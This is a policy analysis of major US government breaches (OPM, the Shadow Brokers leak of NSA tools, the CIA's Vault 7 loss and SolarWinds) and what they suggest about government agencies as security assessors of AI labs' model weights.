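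The earlier warnings are more damaging to OPM. Smart cards would have made a contractor's password much less useful to X2, but OPM began requiring a second form of identification for remote logins only in January 2015. Encryption would probably have helped less than members of Congress supposed. OPM had not encrypted Social Security numbers, but Ozment testified that an intruder with valid credentials could have read them anyway. Esser opened by saying that his office believed OPM's long-standing failures were ultimately to blame for the breach. But when Cummings asked whether the unfixed weaknesses had led to it, Esser said he didn't know enough about how it happened to answer.

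The inspector general's record has flaws too. In 2014 the office downgraded its oldest complaint, about how OPM managed security, from a "material weakness" to a less serious category because OPM had begun to centralise the work. Its auditors were at OPM that summer, while X2 was copying the files, and they didn't notice either, though finding intruders was not their job. The office also part-owned one of the 11 systems without authorization, a database for tracking whether OPM had acted on audit recommendations, which was embarrassing but did not make the audit wrong.

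Esser told Congress that system owners faced no penalty for running without authorization. Seymour extended the lapsed authorizations, and Archuleta testified in June 2015 that every system was now authorized. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for that year nevertheless counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization, and OPM still had no full inventory. Archuleta and Seymour resigned after the breach.

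### The move to the Defense Department

In 2016 President Barack Obama assigned the Defense Department to build and run new computer systems for background investigations. The department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) later took over the investigations themselves for most of the government, and now carries out about two million a year. Because the files moved from a human-resources office to a security agency, DCSA's record is better evidence than OPM's about the government's security professionals.

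The Defense Department's record on the replacement system, the National Background Investigation Services, is mixed at best. The department expected to finish it in 2019. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz 2026), a statement to Congress in February 2026 on behalf of the audit office GAO, gives the current target as the end of the 2027 fiscal year. The department spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones up to 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. After pausing the project in 2024, it largely gave up on building from scratch and decided to modernise the old systems. GAO considered the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had not analysed the risks to the schedule, and since April 2025 officials had postponed at least 46% of the related milestones in the government's vetting reform.

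Delay matters for security because it keeps the systems inherited from OPM in use longer. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024) examined six background-investigation systems, including three of OPM's old ones. DCSA had not carried out the required risk assessments, either for the agency as a whole or for the individual systems. It was also choosing its security controls from an edition of the federal catalogue that NIST had replaced in 2020. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Defense Department agreed with 12. GAO has since marked three as implemented.

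All six systems had received authorization to operate between July and November 2023, so the officials who signed had accepted them without the risk assessments. This is an uncomfortable finding about an agency that took over the work because of a breach, though GAO did not report a new theft, and missing assessments do not prove that the systems were insecure. DCSA also inspects private contractors that hold classified material, which makes it one of the closest existing models for a government assessor of AI labs.

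### Good rules, bad custody

The breach is weak evidence against the credibility of the people who wrote the government's security rules. OPM broke the requirements on smart cards and authorization, and the attacker X2 exploited a gap that smart cards are meant to close. The rules were not enforced, and the same would be true of RAND's security levels if an AI lab promised to meet them and then fell short.

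The case provides little evidence of how well the NSA tests security, because the agency only joined the response to the 2015 discovery. The failed expulsion in 2014 counts more against OPM and Homeland Security, which removed the one intruder they knew about and were confident that they had cleared the network. Testers can make the same mistake by closing the routes they have found and assuming there are no others.

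Esser's office was mostly right but had no power to act on its findings. An assessor of AI labs could be just as accurate and ineffective if a lab's managers could extend their own approval, as Seymour did. DCSA's authorizations in 2023 show the opposite problem, in which an official has the power to refuse and signs anyway.

OPM's worst failure was in how it kept its records. Files on millions of people could be reached with a contractor's login, and OPM kept so much old material that anyone investigated since 2000 was very likely to be affected. The intelligence agencies did not run the network, but the breach still exposed their people, much as GCHQ lost documents through the NSA. A lab that agreed to an NSA assessment would therefore need to know about every other office and contractor that would receive the findings.

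The manuals that X1 took are the closest parallel to those findings. OPM could treat their loss as minor because they contained no personal information, but the manuals described the systems that X2 stole data from a few months later.

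## The Shadow Brokers, 2016 and 2017: NSA hacking tools released to the world

Between August 2016 and April 2017, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of NSA hacking tools. Within three months of the last big release, attackers working for other governments had used them in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The victims included British hospitals and a Danish shipping company, which had no way of knowing what the NSA was storing. The thefts from the NSA in 2013 and from OPM had mostly harmed the US government, its allies and the people in its files, but this loss mostly harmed outsiders.

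The NSA did not publicly confirm that the tools were its own, but few people doubt that they were. Security firms call the tools' makers the Equation Group. In *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security firm Check Point, Itkin and Cohen (2021) say researchers believe the group is Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's main hacking unit. In August 2016, the Intercept found a tracking code from one of the leaked tools in an unpublished NSA manual that Snowden had taken.

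### From the first release to NotPetya

The main events were:

- 13 August 2016 (or the day before): the Shadow Brokers released some sample tools and invited bids for the rest. One sample attacked Cisco firewalls through a flaw that Cisco had not known about.
- 8 January 2017: the group published a list of files which showed that it also had the NSA's Windows tools.
- 14 February: Microsoft called off that month's security updates.
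- 14 March: Microsoft released a patch for the most dangerous of the Windows flaws.
- 14 April: the Shadow Brokers released the Windows tools, including EternalBlue.
- 12 May: WannaCry began to spread.
- 27 June: NotPetya began to spread.

EternalBlue was an exploit, a program that breaks in through a software flaw, in this case one in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. An attacker sent a machine malformed file-sharing messages, Windows mishandled them in memory, and the attacker could then run any program with full control. Nobody had to click on a link or give away a password. DoublePulsar, another of the leaked tools, then gave the attacker a hidden way to load more software.

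An exploit that requires no action by the victim is ideal for a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. WannaCry was a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The US government later blamed North Korea for it. NotPetya looked similar, but its victims could not get their files back even if they paid. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military, which had aimed it at Ukraine and sent it out through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It then spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine.

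### What the attacks cost

Fortune (2017) reported that WannaCry had locked more than 200,000 computers, and a second Fortune story said it had hit at least 150 countries. Cost estimates are rough because most victims never published their own. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, while Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says that WannaCry and NotPetya each cost billions. Wired reported in 2018 that a White House assessment put NotPetya's total cost at more than $10 billion. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, estimated its own losses at up to $300 million.

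WannaCry's effects on Britain's National Health Service are better documented. The National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and that the NHS had probably cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. In 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated the cost at £92 million, most of it for computer work after the attack. Saira Ghafur and colleagues, in a 2019 study of hospital records, valued the lost activity at infected hospitals at £5.9 million and found no rise in deaths. Their figure is compatible with the department's because it excludes the cost of the computer work.

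The NSA is not responsible for all of this. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, and the auditors found that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows machines. NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers, which let it reach patched machines, so it would have done serious damage even without EternalBlue. That argument is weaker for WannaCry, which used the NSA's tools to spread.

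### How the tools got out

No court or public inquiry has said where the Shadow Brokers got the tools. The best-known attempt to work it out is Schneier's May 2017 essay *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, which he described as speculation.

Many people first assumed that somebody had found the tools on a staging server, an outside computer where NSA hackers put their tools to launch attacks. The scripts and working notes in the first release fitted this explanation. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were looking at a mistake of this kind, in which an NSA operator had apparently left tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and admitted it soon afterwards. According to Reuters, the agency then watched for signs that foreign hackers were using the tools, saw none, and did not warn the companies whose products were at risk.

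But the April 2017 release also contained presentations and operational notes, which, as Schneier pointed out, nobody would keep on a staging server. He thought it credible that the group had more than one source and that the later files came from inside the NSA, through an insider's hoard or a break-in. He doubted that a foreign government had a spy there, since no government would expose a working spy by publishing the stolen files. He guessed that Russia had published them, because he could think of only two countries able to steal them and willing to release them, and the other, China, was trying to improve its relations with Washington. This reasoning by elimination works only if a state was responsible. *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (Schneier, 2021) still described the publishers as probably Russian.

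Two NSA workers had taken home the kind of material that the Shadow Brokers released. One was Harold Martin, a contractor with Booz Allen Hamilton, which had also employed Snowden. The FBI arrested him two weeks after the first release and found classified material he had collected over about two decades. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to one count of keeping national defence information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with passing any of it to anyone.

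The Washington Post reported that Martin had more than three quarters of the hacking unit's tools. Politico reported in 2019 that researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, had received odd Twitter messages from an account linked to him shortly before the first release, and had passed them to the NSA. The Shadow Brokers kept publishing while he was in jail, so he was not running those releases, although somebody could have stolen the tools from him.

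Nghia Pho wrote software for the hacking unit and took classified material home between 2010 and 2015. He pleaded guilty in December 2017 to the same offence as Martin and was sentenced to five and a half years in prison. In October 2017, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Russian hackers took NSA files from a worker's home computer after spotting them through Kaspersky's antivirus software. The New York Times later identified the worker as Pho. Kaspersky said its software had picked up some NSA tools on a home computer during an ordinary scan in 2014, and that the company had deleted its copy. No court has found that Russia obtained Pho's files or that the Shadow Brokers published them.

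All of these explanations involve a failure to keep the tools safe, and some of the failures are very basic. If Martin or Pho was the source, the tools left the NSA in an employee's bag or car.

### Other hackers had some of the tools earlier

At least two groups that researchers link to China were using NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. The first evidence came in 2019 from the security company Symantec's *Buckeye*, a study named after one of the groups. Symantec found that Buckeye had attacked a target in Hong Kong with a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar on 31 March 2016, more than a year before the public could download the tool. An hour later the group used the same method against an educational institution in Belgium.

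Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar differed from the one that leaked. It worked on newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which the tool's original developers may have written. Buckeye delivered it with its own tool, using a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not fix until 2019, and never used the NSA's program for managing the full set of hacking tools. Symantec inferred that Buckeye had only a few of the NSA's tools and had not got them from the Shadow Brokers' source. It thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Symantec considered a badly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely, but could not rule out either.

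Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that nobody had noticed for so long. The attacks continued after Buckeye seemed to disband in mid-2017, and Symantec could not tell whether the group had survived or passed the tools to someone else.

Itkin and Cohen found the second case by accident. They were studying Jian, an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to a Chinese group called APT31, and searched a collection of malware for other programs with the same unusual table of settings. The search returned NSA tools from the April 2017 leak, including EpMe, which used the same Windows flaw as Jian to turn limited access to a machine into full control.

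Two teams can find the same flaw independently, so Itkin and Cohen looked for details that exploiting the flaw did not require. Both programs arranged their data in memory the same way and used the same arbitrary values, including a name written in two Asian characters that made no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. One team had clearly copied the other, or both had copied an unknown third team.

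Establishing who copied whom took more work. Jian contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense only in the NSA's set, where EpMe shared parts with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers had also renumbered only some of the settings, apparently because they feared breaking a program they didn't fully understand. The NSA's version dated from 2013, while part of Jian was dated October 2014. Programmers can fake such dates, but the leftover code is hard to explain if APT31 wrote the exploit first.

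The study concludes that APT31 had the NSA's actual files, not just a recording of network traffic. It suggests that APT31 might have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or another network that APT31 was watching, or might have taken them by breaking into the NSA's own attack servers. Only the last would be a failure of storage, since in the other two cases the NSA would have lost the tool by using it, a risk every hacking agency runs. APT31's copy, Jian, may then have come back to the United States, since the American defence company Lockheed Martin caught it and reported it to Microsoft.

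### The warning to Microsoft and the rules on disclosure

The NSA's defenders can point out that it limited the damage. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw EternalBlue exploited after learning of the theft, which would explain why Microsoft had a patch ready a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool. WannaCry would probably have been far worse if users had not had that month and the next to install the patch.

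But the warning came late. According to a September 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the government had found the flaw many years earlier and chose to keep it for intelligence work. The Post's sources said the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published two days after WannaCry struck, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that governments were stockpiling flaws they couldn't protect. He compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison is a bit unfair to the NSA, because a patch can disarm a stolen exploit but not a stolen missile. It is too kind in another way, because thieves can copy an exploit as often as they like.

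The government decides which flaws to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A board from about ten departments and agencies weighs a flaw's intelligence value against the danger to everyone who uses the product. War Room says EternalBlue's flaw went through this process. The Trump administration published the rules on 15 November 2017, amid concern about the lost tools (The Washington Times, 2017). The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* says its main aim is to put the public's interest in cybersecurity first. It tells the board to consider how likely attackers are to discover a flaw or otherwise learn of it, which should cover theft, and to review the flaws it keeps every year. The NSA provides the board's secretariat, although it is the agency with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret.

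In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it doesn't show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited could count as disclosed, however long the NSA had used it first.

Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, now thinks it needs to change. In *After the Flood*, published in September, Daniel and the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey (2026) argue that AI is about to produce so many flaws that the current way of deciding which to keep will no longer work. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers.

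The numbers support him. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the count of publicly disclosed flaws for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Most would never come before the board, but even a small share would strain a body that argues over flaws one at a time. The case for keeping any single flaw secret has also weakened. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could use up the flaws that government hackers depend on. If a rival's AI system is likely to find a flaw within weeks, the NSA gains less by keeping it secret, and the public runs a greater risk in the meantime.

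Telling software makers everything at once has problems too. Hendrix and Faler describe November outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, the NSA itself and others, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. Executive Order 14409 does little to help. *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out that it covers how to benchmark machine-found flaws but not how to report them to the people who must fix them. The administration tried to fill that gap on 14 July with Gold Eagle, a programme in which government and industry coordinate fixes, described in FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

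### The stock of attacks that a tester builds up

The leaked tools are impressive evidence of the NSA's ability to test defences. EternalBlue stayed secret for years and worked on most of the world's Windows computers, and APT31 copied EpMe without fully understanding it. A lab wondering whether it could stop a first-rate state attacker would learn a lot from the people who wrote these programs.

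Good testers accumulate working attacks and lists of unfixed flaws, and the Shadow Brokers case shows that a thief could use these against many more organisations than the lab under inspection. AI labs use much of the same software and hardware, and several rent computers from the same few cloud companies. If testers found a serious flaw in a cloud company's software while examining one lab, anyone who stole their notes could use it against the other labs, and against banks and hospitals that had never agreed to the test. Private testers pose the same risk, and some have lost tools of their own.

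Using the tools also exposes them. If the NSA tested a lab with its best exploits while a foreign service was already inside the lab's network, the intruder could record the attack, as Buckeye probably did, and learn both the exploit and how to get into the lab. The NSA might therefore hold back its best tools, which would make the test easier than an attack by a determined state. A lab aiming for SL5 would need to know whether the NSA had done so.

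An agency that inspects a lab also has a conflict of interest. If it finds a valuable flaw in common software, it has a reason to keep quiet, because the same flaw might let it into a foreign government's computers. The lab would stay exposed and might never learn that its inspector knew. The lab and the agency could agree in advance that testers will report every flaw to the lab and the software's maker within a fixed time, and will delete the working exploit once there is a fix. The government's disclosure rules leave room for such agreements. They would not cover flaws the NSA knew about before it arrived, and the agency is unlikely to disclose those for the sake of one inspection.

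## Vault 7, 2016 and 2017: the CIA's inquiry into its own failure

On 7 March 2017, seven months after the Shadow Brokers' first release, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. This loss involves much less guesswork than the NSA's, because a jury has decided who took the tools and the CIA's own investigators described how the agency's security failed to prevent the theft. The government has released their account, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), with heavy redactions.

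Developers at the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the unit that carries out the CIA's hacking operations, built the tools on a network called DevLAN. The task force called the theft the largest data loss in the CIA's history. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had published detailed descriptions of 35 tools, along with user guides and a limited amount of source code.

### One developer and an open session

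Joshua Schulte wrote software for the unit from 2012 to 2016 and for a time administered one of its servers. *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, gives the prosecutors' account of the theft. In March 2016 managers moved him to another branch after a feud with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to give himself control of a project he had lost in the move. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered another division to take over the developers' administrator rights.

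But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and it kept working after he lost his rights. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his rights, break into the backups and copy the unit's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped its drives by 5 May.

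The CIA had caught him misusing his access and acted within weeks, but it still lost the files. OPM had made a similar mistake two years earlier, when it expelled one intruder but missed another.

Schulte stood trial three times. In March 2020 a jury found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but could not agree on the main charges. He represented himself at the second trial, in July 2022, and the jury convicted him of espionage and hacking. A third jury convicted him in September 2023 over images of child sexual abuse that the FBI had found on his computer. On 1 February 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison. RCFP, a group that defends press freedom, called this the longest sentence so far for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying for a foreign state. The sentence also covers the abuse images, so its length reflects more than how seriously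 the court took the leak.

Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Schulte CIPA Transcripts*, from emptywheel, a blog that followed the trials closely, repeats a report that Furman put the damage at $300 million. No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed, perhaps because WikiLeaks released so little source code. But emptywheel points out that nobody has publicly accounted for most of the code Schulte took.

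### Why the estimate runs from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes

The task force estimated that the thief took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, equivalent to 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages in Microsoft Word. The upper estimate is almost 190 times the lower. Both are one team's estimates of a single quantity, unlike the published figures for Snowden's documents, and the team had very few records to work from.

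DevLAN had no user activity monitoring, software that records what people do on a network to help detect theft. It also lacked what the task force called a robust server audit capability, a dependable record of what happened on each server. With both, investigators could probably have looked up which files someone had copied. Instead, they made what they called "educated assumptions" about the size and timing of the loss.

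Some of those assumptions came from what WikiLeaks had published. The task force judged that WikiLeaks held everything in two parts of DevLAN: Stash, which stored source code, and Confluence, where staff shared notes and guides. It was less sure about the Gold folder, which held the final versions of the tools and was several terabytes in size. If the thief took even one or two folders that large, the total stolen would be much higher.

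Evidence at the first trial seems to have narrowed the range. According to an emptywheel post quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier (2020), *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, Schulte had tried to make sure that one terabyte of data transferred properly and then wiped two terabyte drives, and the CIA later became more certain about the amount. That points to a figure much nearer the low end.

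The CIA did not know it had lost anything until WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year after the theft. If a hostile state had taken the files and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems, the computers that operational units run for themselves. After he came under suspicion, Schulte wrote in a note, quoted by emptywheel, that stolen tools are worth far more to a foreign service if their owner doesn't know they are gone.

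This is probably the task force's most damaging finding about the CIA as a custodian. A lab that gave an agency a list of its weaknesses would want to hear quickly if someone stole the list, so that it could fix them before anyone exploited them. An agency that kept the list on a network like DevLAN might not know about the theft. The finding also means the known breaches are a poor guide to the total, since the public learned of this one only because the thief wanted publicity for the files.

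### What was wrong with DevLAN

The task force listed the unit's main failings, and trial evidence shows how several of them helped Schulte:

- **Shared passwords.** Users shared administrator passwords, which makes it hard to tell from a log who did what. According to emptywheel's *What is the root user?*, testimony at the first trial showed that Schulte himself had set up the shared password for "root", the account with full control of a machine.
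- **Removable media.** The network had no effective controls on thumb drives and discs. The emptywheel passage under Schneier's post mentions evidence that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his CIA workstation.
- **Little separation.** The unit had not compartmented most of its sensitive tools, so access to them did not depend on whether a person needed that particular tool.
- **Old data.** Users could reach historical files indefinitely. Schulte copied a backup that was months old.
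- **No plan for a leak.** The unit had not prepared ways to limit the damage if its tools became public.

Most of these would have been familiar to anyone who had read about Snowden. The task force admitted that the CIA had "moved too slowly" to adopt safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies. The Shadow Brokers started publishing four months after the theft, too late to serve as a warning against it. But their leaks gave the CIA a good reason to check whether its own tools were safe, seven months before WikiLeaks showed that they weren't.

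The task force blamed the unit's priorities. Under pressure to meet operational needs, the unit had built cyber weapons "at the expense of securing their own systems", and its culture too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. The task force thought it unfair to blame the unit's current managers, most of whom had arrived after the theft.

The failure is hard to put down to ignorance. According to the prosecutors, the unit's developers made tools for operations in which someone with access to the target's network helps to break into it. Their expertise in what an insider can do did not protect their own network. The same may be true of other agencies, so a lab with evidence that an agency is a skilled tester still knows fairly little about how the agency looks after its files.

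The task force recommended stricter handling of offensive tools and zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker does not know about or that nobody has patched. It wanted the CIA to keep the knowledge, the tools and the people apart, and to give each person access only to what their work required. An assessor could apply the same rule to its findings about a lab. For example, the person who tested the lab's building does not need to see the flaws in its servers.

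### How a "woefully lax" network passed inspection

The task force called DevLAN's day-to-day security "woefully lax", but recorded in the same paragraph that the network "had been certified and accredited". Certification is the technical check that comes before accreditation. The task force also agreed with the unit that DevLAN had met every CIA requirement at the time of the theft.

If DevLAN still met its security requirements when Schulte stole from it, those requirements must have been too weak. Practice may also have slipped after the network was approved, since the task force wrote that security "had become" lax. The requirements were certainly too weak on user activity monitoring, which the CIA did not require on DevLAN or its other mission systems. On shared passwords and thumb drives, either the rules allowed what the unit was doing or nobody had checked whether it was following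 them, and both possibilities weaken the CIA's credibility as a judge of security.

DevLAN had its authorization, and its files were still stolen. Keeping OPM's authorizations up to date would therefore not necessarily have protected OPM's files. OPM's Donna Seymour called an authorization mere documentation, and that is a fair description of DevLAN's.

The task force traced the weak requirements to how the CIA divided responsibility. A central department ran the main office network, or enterprise system. For years, operational units had built their own systems outside that department's control, arguing that they needed speed and special functions. The task force called these systems "shadow IT" and wrote that their owners could decide "how or if they will police themselves". No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure from design to retirement, so nobody was accountable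 when one was insecure.

The CIA's insider-threat programme had the same gap. Its frequent reviews and training for privileged users, people with special rights on a network, covered only those on the enterprise system, not the administrators of mission systems or the developers who wrote hacking tools. The medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices also did not always share what they knew with one another or with a person's managers, and the task force concluded that the CIA had failed to act together on warning signs. The task force attributed the slow spread of monitoring to mission systems partly to spending choices and partly to "cultural resistance".

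An AI lab could easily end up with the same division. It might monitor its office laptops well but let researchers run the computers that hold the weights under looser rules, because they were in a hurry and the usual controls got in the way. An inspector who checked only whether the lab had followed its own policies might pass it, as the CIA passed DevLAN. A better inspector would ask a tester with an ordinary administrator's rights to try to copy the weights, then see whether anyone noticed.

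It is less clear how far this counts against government assessors in general, because the CIA, like the NSA after Snowden, was judging its own work. The NSA is also more likely than the CIA to serve as an assessor, and nothing suggests that it had any part in approving DevLAN. But any assessor's accreditation is only as good as the requirements behind it. If the NSA approved a lab against secret requirements, outsiders could not tell whether the approval was more demanding than DevLAN's.

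### What the CIA did better

The task force described the CIA as an early leader in securing its enterprise system, which had the monitoring that DevLAN lacked. The CIA therefore knew how to monitor a network, which makes the state of DevLAN harder to excuse. It also means that a lab could learn something useful from the people who ran the enterprise system.

The Gold folder was better protected too. The task force had "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have it, because of this protection, because the folder's size made it harder to export, and because WikiLeaks had published older material from Stash when newer and easier-to-use versions were in Gold. The point about size gives some support to the idea that the size of a file of model weights helps to protect it. But the task force was judging what WikiLeaks held, not what Schulte took, and prosecutors later said he had copied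 the entire archive.

The inquiry's candour is also to the CIA's credit. The task force was writing for the agency's leaders and repeatedly used the word "failed" about the agency. An organisation that can write this way about itself can presumably assess others frankly.

The CIA did not volunteer any of this to the public. Prosecutors introduced the report as evidence at Schulte's first trial, in early 2020, and emptywheel credits a small news outlet, Inner City Press, with fighting for its release. It got little attention until June, when Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a redacted excerpt. His office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* says he obtained it from the Justice Department. Without a prosecution, outsiders would probably still not know that the CIA had accredited the network. They cannot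 know how many similar reports exist, at the CIA or elsewhere, about breaches that never reached a court.

### The exemption from civilian directives

Wyden published the excerpt to support his criticism of a 2014 law. It let the Department of Homeland Security order federal agencies to adopt particular security measures, but exempted the intelligence agencies. Wyden wrote to John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, that Congress had reasonably expected those agencies to go further than others without being told to. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* quotes his conclusion that the exemption "was a mistake".

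Wyden's examples were fairly basic, as Nextgov's *CIA Report Prompts Call for DHS Cyber Authority Over Intelligence Agencies* (2020) shows. In 2017 Homeland Security had told civilian agencies to adopt DMARC, a standard that helps mail systems reject messages with a forged sender, and nearly 80% of government domains had done so. Wyden's staff used public tools to check the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, and Ratcliffe's office, and found that none of the three had it. The intelligence agencies also had yet to carry out 22 cybersecurity recommendations from their inspector general. Wyden also asked about the agencies' shared top-secret network, which lacked multifactor login (a second proof of identity besides a password), according to Smith's *Sen. Wyden Questions IC's Cybersecurity Posture*.

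None of these measures would have stopped Schulte. DMARC protects against forged email, and he was an authorised user who already had an administrator session open. The OPM case also shows that outside rules achieve little if an agency ignores them. Wyden's better point was that nobody outside the intelligence agencies could make them meet even minimum standards, and the CIA had left DevLAN poorly secured.

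President Joe Biden closed part of the gap in January 2022. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) allowed the NSA's director, rather than Homeland Security, to issue binding directives on national security systems, including the CIA's. When Homeland Security issued a directive for civilian agencies, the NSA had to consider whether to adopt it too and report its decision within seven days. The memorandum also gave agencies 180 days to introduce multifactor login and encryption.

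Two provisions limited the effect. Each agency remained responsible for accrediting its own systems, which is how DevLAN had won approval. The head of an agency could also exempt a system that supported intelligence work if the requirements were impracticable or contrary to national security, and a network for building hacking tools might well have qualified. But the agency head had to notify the NSA, explain why the risk was acceptable and describe what would happen if someone broke in. For DevLAN, that would have forced someone senior to consider the risk before 2017.

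President Donald Trump replaced these rules in June 2026. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported that the White House announced the new policy a week after Trump's memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* moves most of the power to issue binding directives from the NSA to the Committee on National Security Systems, though the NSA can still issue directives in an emergency. The committee now has four members, who represent the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence, the White House budget office and the NSA. The CIA's director can only recommend an adviser. NIST's standards become the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise.

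On paper, the CIA can no longer set the minimum security standards for its own mission systems, which is much of what Wyden wanted. But the exemption from Homeland Security's directives remains, and Trump added a clause saying that no measure may impede intelligence activities. An agency could use that clause to resist almost any control that slowed its operations, and the CIA's units had cited the need for speed to justify running their own systems.

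Trump also told the NSA to assess the security of these systems across the government and to run a centre that evaluates and certifies them. The NSA may examine another agency's systems for weaknesses, provided it tells that agency's chief information officer first. Its supporters want it to do a similar job at AI labs, although the CIA has more secrets than a lab and more experience of resisting outside inspection.

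## SolarWinds, 2020: federal networks entered through trusted software

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into US federal agencies, many of them through a back door in Orion, network management software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Unlike Snowden and Schulte, who took files from the agencies they worked for, the SVR came in from outside, and a lab aiming for SL5 has to stop that kind of state attack. The government's sensors missed the back door for about nine months, until a private security firm found it. Critics take this as evidence that intelligence agencies can't recognise a first-rate state operation even on the government's own networks.

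### How a trusted update let the intruders in

The SVR used a supply-chain compromise, which means reaching a target by tampering with a product or supplier that it trusts. Executives from SolarWinds and three other companies explained the method at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). It had four main stages:

1. **Getting into the supplier.** The intruders were in SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), which took the date from the company's chief executive. That October they put some harmless code into Orion as a trial run, to see whether it would reach the finished product.
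2. **Tampering with the build.** Programmers write source code, and an automated build process turns it into the program that customers install. The intruders left the source code alone and planted a tool in the build process, which added the back door at the last step. SolarWinds then signed the update digitally as usual, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine.
3. **Waiting.** SolarWinds sent out the tampered updates between March and June 2020. Once installed, the back door did nothing for up to two weeks, then sent a small signal that told the intruders whose network it was on.
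4. **Choosing targets.** The intruders ignored most of these networks. In the few they wanted, they stole the keys that a network uses to vouch for its users, and then logged in as members of staff. They could read email and documents in Microsoft's cloud without passing a second login check.

The back door went to customers who followed security advice and installed updates promptly. An inspector visiting one of them that summer would have found genuine, signed, up-to-date software and probably counted it as a strength. AI labs also run a lot of other companies' software near their weights. A more useful inspection would assume that an intruder already controls one of those products and test how far the intruder could get.

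### 18,000 customers and nine agencies

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers had received a tampered update. In *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, his testimony as CISA's acting director, Wales (2021) called these customers "exposed" and used "compromised" only for the much smaller number whose networks the intruders went on to explore. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in that smaller group, figures CyberScoop repeats. Treating all 18,000 as victims of theft overstates the number more than a hundredfold.

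The smaller count is also somewhat imprecise. Some victims didn't use SolarWinds products, and Wales said some break-ins to Microsoft email accounts happened before the back door went out, by a route nobody had identified. Microsoft, which could see only what happened in its own cloud, told the Senate it knew of about 60 victims.

The White House gave the number of agencies without naming them, but most of the names came out in other ways:

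- **Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury:** Fortune (2020) named all three in December, citing Reuters. Within Commerce, a letter published by Senator Moran's office (2020) identified the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on telecoms policy.
- **Justice:** about 3% of the department's Microsoft email accounts, according to Vanian (2021), in *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack*.
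- **State, Energy and NASA:** news reports named these, among others.

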